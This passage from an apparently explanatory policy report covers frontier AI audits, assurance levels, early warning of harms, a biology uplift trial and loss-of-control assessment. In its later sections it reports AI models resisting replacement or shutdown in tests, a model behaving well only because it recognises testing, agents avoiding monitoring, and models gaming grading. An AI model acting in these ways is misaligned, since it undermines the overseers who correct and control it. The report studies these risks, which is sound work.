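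| AL2, grey-box | Also see some of the model's internal states and retrain it on chosen data, with substantial background information | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3, white-box | Inspect and change the model's internal states freely, with comprehensive background information | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

With black-box access, an evaluator can test whether users can get around a model's safeguards. This access can include a "helpful-only" version of the model. But the evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and may need hundreds of attempts to see a rare answer once. With grey-box access, the evaluator can read the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. If the model would pick the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about weapons 1% of the time, the evaluator may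 see that figure directly. This is less useful for long tasks, where success depends on thousands of words.

White-box access suits the hardest question, whether a model has dangerous abilities or hidden behaviours that never show up in its ordinary answers, but it also carries the greatest risk of theft. Even the probabilities available through grey-box access can help someone work out a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks, for example by letting evaluators work on the company's premises or send approved operations to servers that never release the weights.

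Time matters as much as access. Evaluators who have three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they tend to find only obvious problems. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer access can delay a release, and the developer may change the model while evaluators are still testing an old version.

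### Auditing the company as well as the model

System safety assessment examines how a model interacts with the people, procedures and incentives around it. The 2026 edition gives the example of a company that discovers worrying behaviour in its model shortly before release. The company might quickly escalate the problem and work to fix it, or it might play the problem down to focus on other priorities, so the same model could pose very different risks. Engineers have long used such assessments for aircraft and nuclear reactors, to find out whether a system stays safe when a part fails, someone makes a mistake or an insider turns against the organisation.

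The 2026 edition reports that audits of this kind are uncommon in AI. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading AI company's safety culture. Outside evaluators mostly tested models, often with no more access than ordinary users have.

An accurate audit of one model can still mislead people about the company. The company may keep a riskier version for its own staff or a special customer, or it may give the model new tools or loosen a filter after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when it is part of an agent that takes a long series of actions. A company that protects its public product well may store the model's weights carelessly, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards that the auditor approved. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine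 a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its AI systems.

### Four levels of assurance

No audit can examine everything, so readers need to know how confident they can be in a clean report. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, even if that conclusion is that the company's safeguards are poor.

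| Level | Length and rough cost | What a clean report would mean | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | No glaring problems in one system, if the company's statements are true | Abilities that are hard to elicit; gaps between written policy and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Direct evidence supports the company's claims in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; deliberate deception |
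| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The claims very probably hold across the company, with no large hidden training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampering with hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The claims hold even if the company is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

An AAL-1 auditor of GPT-6 Astra could have run its own cyberattack tests. An AAL-2 auditor could also have repeated some of OpenAI's tests and read the records of how the company decided that the model met its Critical threshold.

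AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples of it. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and they expected AAL-2 to become achievable by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. AAL-3 needs reliable ways to account for a company's use of computing power, and AAL-4 would add unannounced inspections and physical tests of chips. Brundage and colleagues thought that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were very unsure of those dates.

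Audit prices are small compared with the billions that a leading AI system can cost, so they probably don't keep the largest developers from getting lower-level audits. Skilled people are scarcer than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation.

Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, who coordinated the writing of both editions of the Singapore Consensus, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, as did Yoshua Bengio. The two documents' agreement on the need for audits therefore counts as less than two separate endorsements. Other co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from demand for audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes its accounts of the levels as preliminary sketches and has no data on how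 many problems an audit at each level would catch.

### Can anyone trust the auditors?

An auditor whose income comes from the company under audit has a reason to please it. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard show how much harm this can do. Brundage and colleagues would forbid payments that depend on the audit's result and require a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers. They admit these rules aren't enough, because an auditor may still soften a report in the hope of future work or continued access to models. Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay instead. Insurers have a particularly good reason to want accurate results, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, and Brundage and colleagues don't choose between them.

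Audits can also turn into box-ticking, because developers who know what is on the checklist can satisfy it without making their systems safer. The proposed remedy is to fix the goals of an audit but let auditors choose their methods and widen their enquiries when they find something suspicious. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors in the United States. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that conflicts of interest and excessive attention to procedure remain problems in financial auditing, even after the reforms that followed Enron.

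The hardest objection to answer is that audit results go out of date. A developer can change a model's tools, instructions or filters within days of an audit. Under the proposal, each report would list the conditions it depends on, and its certification would lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions no longer held. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, major releases as they happen, and the behaviour of live systems continuously. This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on knowing which changes matter, and the field has not agreed on how large a change in a model should trigger a new audit.

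### Audits in law and practice

In late 2026, outside checks are still largely voluntary. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to independent external evaluation if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is optional, but it gives a developer a presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January. The code requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues designed their three levels to fill that gap. The AI Act itself allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

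Singapore has concentrated on testing products built with AI. In 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation ran a Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies that use generative AI with specialist testers, and followed it with a longer-running testing sandbox. These schemes help build a market for testing, but they don't check a frontier developer's assessment of its own models. In October 2026 METR published an outside review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, in which it found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring.

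Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Yearly audits are frequent enough to check who can stop a release and whether staff follow the company's safety rules, but far too slow to keep up with individual models, as OpenAI's quick reversal over Astra's successor shows.

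## How can harms be anticipated before they happen?

Some harms from AI become visible only after millions of people have used a system, and others could be too severe to wait for. Policymakers therefore face what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma". Measures taken before anyone has observed a harm may prove unnecessary or ineffective. But the 2025 *Singapore Consensus* warns that waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the harm at all. The 2026 edition describes the consequences of waiting more mildly, as the systematic neglect of certain risks.

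The dilemma is less severe for measures that are cheap or easy to reverse. Monitoring a product costs far less than banning it and produces evidence for the next decision. Both editions recommend assessing risks early, either by observing how AI already affects people or by borrowing techniques from fields such as nuclear safety to analyse harms that have not yet occurred.

### Early warnings from users

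In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) examined whether public posts could have given early warning of emotional dependence on chatbots. They used software to group 137,154 posts from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users, by topic and tracked each topic's share of daily posts from December 2022 to November 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy grew from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship grew from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began rising steadily soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

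The researchers then ran the posts in date order through a monitoring method that raises an alert when a topic becomes significantly more common. It would have raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024. GPT-4o's behaviour became widely debated in public only in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an extremely sycophantic update. This gap seems to be the basis for the 2026 edition's statement that the signal came nearly six months before mainstream journalists broke the news.

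That lead is less impressive than it sounds, because a Washington Post article on AI therapy, cited by Dai and colleagues, had appeared on 25 October 2024, four days before the alert. OpenAI had also discussed emotional reliance in a safety document that August. But most early press coverage relied on individual stories, so the posts would have added evidence of a trend.

The researchers also knew in hindsight which topic to look for, whereas a real monitoring team would have to choose which of many growing topics to investigate. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT, for example, would have triggered an alert at about the same time, despite giving no obvious reason to worry. When the researchers defined the therapy topic from the earliest posts alone, they got no alert.

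Usage statistics can also understate a topic's importance. OpenAI's economists found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Yet according to Dai and colleagues, emotional engagement featured in at least 30.5% of posts complaining about GPT-5 in the week after its release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites another OpenAI figure, that about 0.15% of weekly users, or 150,000 people per 100 million, show signs of possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

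None of these figures measures how many people were harmed, and Reddit users are younger, more male and more educated than the general population. To find out whether a chatbot damages mental health, researchers need field tests, which study people using AI in realistic conditions. The Singapore Consensus recommends starting with small, controlled tests and expanding them gradually, as in clinical drug trials.

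### Does AI help novices in a laboratory?

Field tests can also measure how much AI would help someone cause harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public uplift study in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use both the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

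Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The trial provides no evidence that AI helped novices complete these tasks, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. In a companion survey, biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

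Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and a larger share of that group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

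AI helped novices much more with biology tasks on a computer than in the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The difference would make sense if manual skill is the main obstacle in a laboratory. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A developer that tests only whether its model can answer virology questions may therefore overestimate what a novice could do with the answers.

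The laboratory trial does not justify complacency about current models, because it used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also covered only novices, so it shows little about how AI would help a trained biologist. However, participants had an easier task than a real attacker, who would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory.

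Such studies are hard to combine into a larger body of evidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that organisations define "uplift" differently. The UK's AI Security Institute uses the term for studies of harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model to the next. People in the comparison group may also use AI without permission, and models may change during a study. In the biology trial, four people in the internet group reported occasional AI use, though leaving them out did not change the conclusions, and the AI group gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end.

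### Why effects on jobs are hard to attribute

Researchers can't randomly choose which of a country's employers get AI, as they could with participants in a laboratory experiment, so they have to compare occupations that differ in many other ways. Studies of young workers published in 2026 reached different conclusions.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that in the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially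 reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. An employer can hire fewer young people without shrinking if fewer of its existing staff leave. The Canadian finding is still a reason not to attribute every fall in hiring to AI. Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs removes the effect of a recession that hits both equally, but not of a shock that hits exposed jobs harder. Higher interest rates, for instance, might hurt software companies more than hospitals. Records of which employers adopted AI, and when, would help researchers separate these causes.

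### Analysing harms that have not happened

Observation helps little with disasters that have never occurred. For these, the 2025 edition recommends techniques used in other industries and lists several. In scenario analysis, experts work out how a harm might unfold. Probabilistic risk assessment, common in nuclear and aerospace engineering, combines the chances of individual failures into an overall estimate. In the Delphi method, experts give their estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The 2026 edition keeps the recommendation but omits the list of techniques.

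Suppose criminals try to trick companies into transferring money, and each successful attempt costs the company $5 million.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Success rate | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 2% | $10 million |
| AI makes attempts more convincing | 100 | 5% | $25 million |
| AI also doubles the number of attempts | 200 | 5% | $50 million |

An uplift study can inform only the success rate. The number of attempts depends on how many criminals adopt AI and how cheap AI makes each attempt, so analysts need crime data or expert judgement to estimate it. A study could correctly find that AI raises the success rate from 2% to 5%, but a loss estimate that ignored the change in attempts could still miss half of the final loss.

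An event tree breaks the success rate into steps. Suppose a fraudulent message has a 50% chance of getting past the company's email filter. If it does, there is a 20% chance that an employee believes it and orders the payment, and then a 20% chance that the bank fails to stop the transfer. Multiplying the three gives a success rate of 2%. If AI makes the messages so convincing that employees believe half of them, the rate rises to 5%. The tree also shows where a defence would help. If the bank halved its failure rate, losses would halve too, however convincing the messages became.

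Such estimates can seem more precise than they are. In the biology trial, the forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with AI would succeed, about five times the actual rate. Multiplying several estimates that inaccurate could produce a scientific-looking answer that is badly wrong.

A policymaker who refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do, however, and that decision will rest on an unstated guess. Written estimates at least let others challenge each assumption. Analysts can also give ranges and check whether the decision changes within them. Suppose a safeguard costs $8 million a year and would halve the fraud losses. It would save only $5 million if the expected loss is $10 million, but $12.5 million if the loss is $25 million. The success rate is then worth studying further, because it could change the decision. This argument for estimating risk is convincing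 for fraud, which happens often enough for analysts to correct their estimates, but it is much weaker for an unprecedented catastrophe, where the range may be so wide that it supports any decision.

### Safety cases

A developer can use this kind of analysis in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low in a given use. The developer starts with a main claim, for example that its AI assistant will not substantially increase fraud. It then divides this into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The smaller claims might be that the assistant refuses most fraudulent requests and that monitoring catches most of the rest.

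Safety cases change the evidence dilemma by requiring the developer to argue that a system is safe, instead of requiring critics to prove that it is dangerous. But the developer also chooses the argument and may overlook a danger that would undermine it. For example, a case that relies on good behaviour in tests fails if the model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. The 2025 edition calls for a safety case to "convincingly demonstrate" safety. The 2026 edition more realistically calls for the developer to model the risks, state its assumptions and argue convincingly.

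### Assessing loss of control

Loss of control is a scenario in which AI systems operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus calls assessing this scenario "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Both editions cite the International AI Safety Report in stating that current AI capabilities are insufficient to cause loss of control.

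Researchers make the problem more manageable by studying the abilities and tendencies that a loss of control would require. Recent experiments cited in the 2026 edition examine whether AI agents can copy themselves, resist being shut down or improve the software they run on. In particular test scenarios, some models have used their limited abilities to undermine control, for instance to avoid being replaced. The 2026 edition presents these results as early evidence about individual abilities and tendencies, not as evidence that today's systems could escape control entirely. This reading is reasonable because a real loss of control would probably require several abilities to work together against people trying to stop it. Repeating the experiments on each new model would show whether these abilities and tendencies are getting stronger.

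The 2026 edition's judgement on current capabilities needs regular review. It dates from July, before OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Both editions list cyberattacks among the relevant abilities. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI said in July that their models had acted on their own, and that in September OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. These incidents fall well short of a permanent loss of control, but they are a reason to test the components more often.

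The 2026 edition also gives more attention to routes to losing control of AI that do not require a model to turn against its developer. Someone could deliberately release a highly autonomous agent, and the edition cites existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Another route is gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and political influence. Testing a model's tendencies would not reveal whether someone plans to release it, and gradual disempowerment might not involve a misbehaving model. To assess gradual disempowerment, researchers would have to study which decisions institutions hand over to AI and whether the institutions could take them back.

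### How far do experts disagree?

The 2025 edition quotes the International AI Safety Report's statement that some experts considered loss of control within the next several years implausible, while others considered it likely. The 2026 edition's chapter on risk assessment omits this passage, but experts still disagree widely.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...* (November 2026). The worry is that developers reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

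In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to improve quickly. But they argue that how fast it affects society will depend largely on how people and organisations change. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

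The disagreement depends partly on whether AI can gain power without people's cooperation. If its influence depends on organisations choosing to adopt it, they have time to notice problems and respond. If a model can seize resources or evade restrictions by itself, slow adoption offers much less protection. Better evidence on the components of loss of control could narrow the disagreement.

Surveys of timelines are less helpful here. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, answered 2047. But people could lose control of AI before it reaches that level, or keep control long afterwards.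 The panel also answered in April and May, before Astra's release. Panels would be more useful if they also predicted results due within months, such as how the next model will do on a particular test, because researchers could then check who tends to be right.

### The incident data that forecasts need

Forecasters can correct their estimates only if they find out what went wrong in practice, and a single year of data may mislead them. In the fraud example, even if the success rate stayed at 2%, five or more of the 100 attempts would succeed in about one year in twenty. In such a year, AI would appear to have raised the rate to 5% or more. Near misses, in which something fails without causing harm, are usually more common than disasters and so provide more data.

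Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents on 28 October 2026, at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. According to AsiaOne, he said that knowledge about the safety of frontier models currently comes from their developers, although businesses and governments that use the models also encounter serious failures. Participating countries would first agree on categories of incidents and what information to share, then explore ways to exchange it securely. The pilot would include near misses that existing rules do not require anyone to report. Wong drew on the example of aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents to improve safety standards.

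At a closed-door meeting in Singapore earlier that month, governments had already called on Anthropic and OpenAI to report AI-enabled cyberattacks faster and more openly, according to Ng (2026) in *Singapore International Cyber Week*.

Common categories would let countries combine their reports, but forecasters would also need to know how much people use AI. If reports double while use grows tenfold, the number of reported incidents per use has fallen by 80%. Reports may also increase only because people are more willing to file them. Voluntary reporting also creates bias, because a company that discloses its failures can look less safe than a competitor that hides them. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) notes that Wong wants any exchange to respect security and commercial sensitivities, which might make companies more willing to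 take part. Finland and Norway said expert-level talks would follow, but they set no timetable and did not say the pilot would go ahead.
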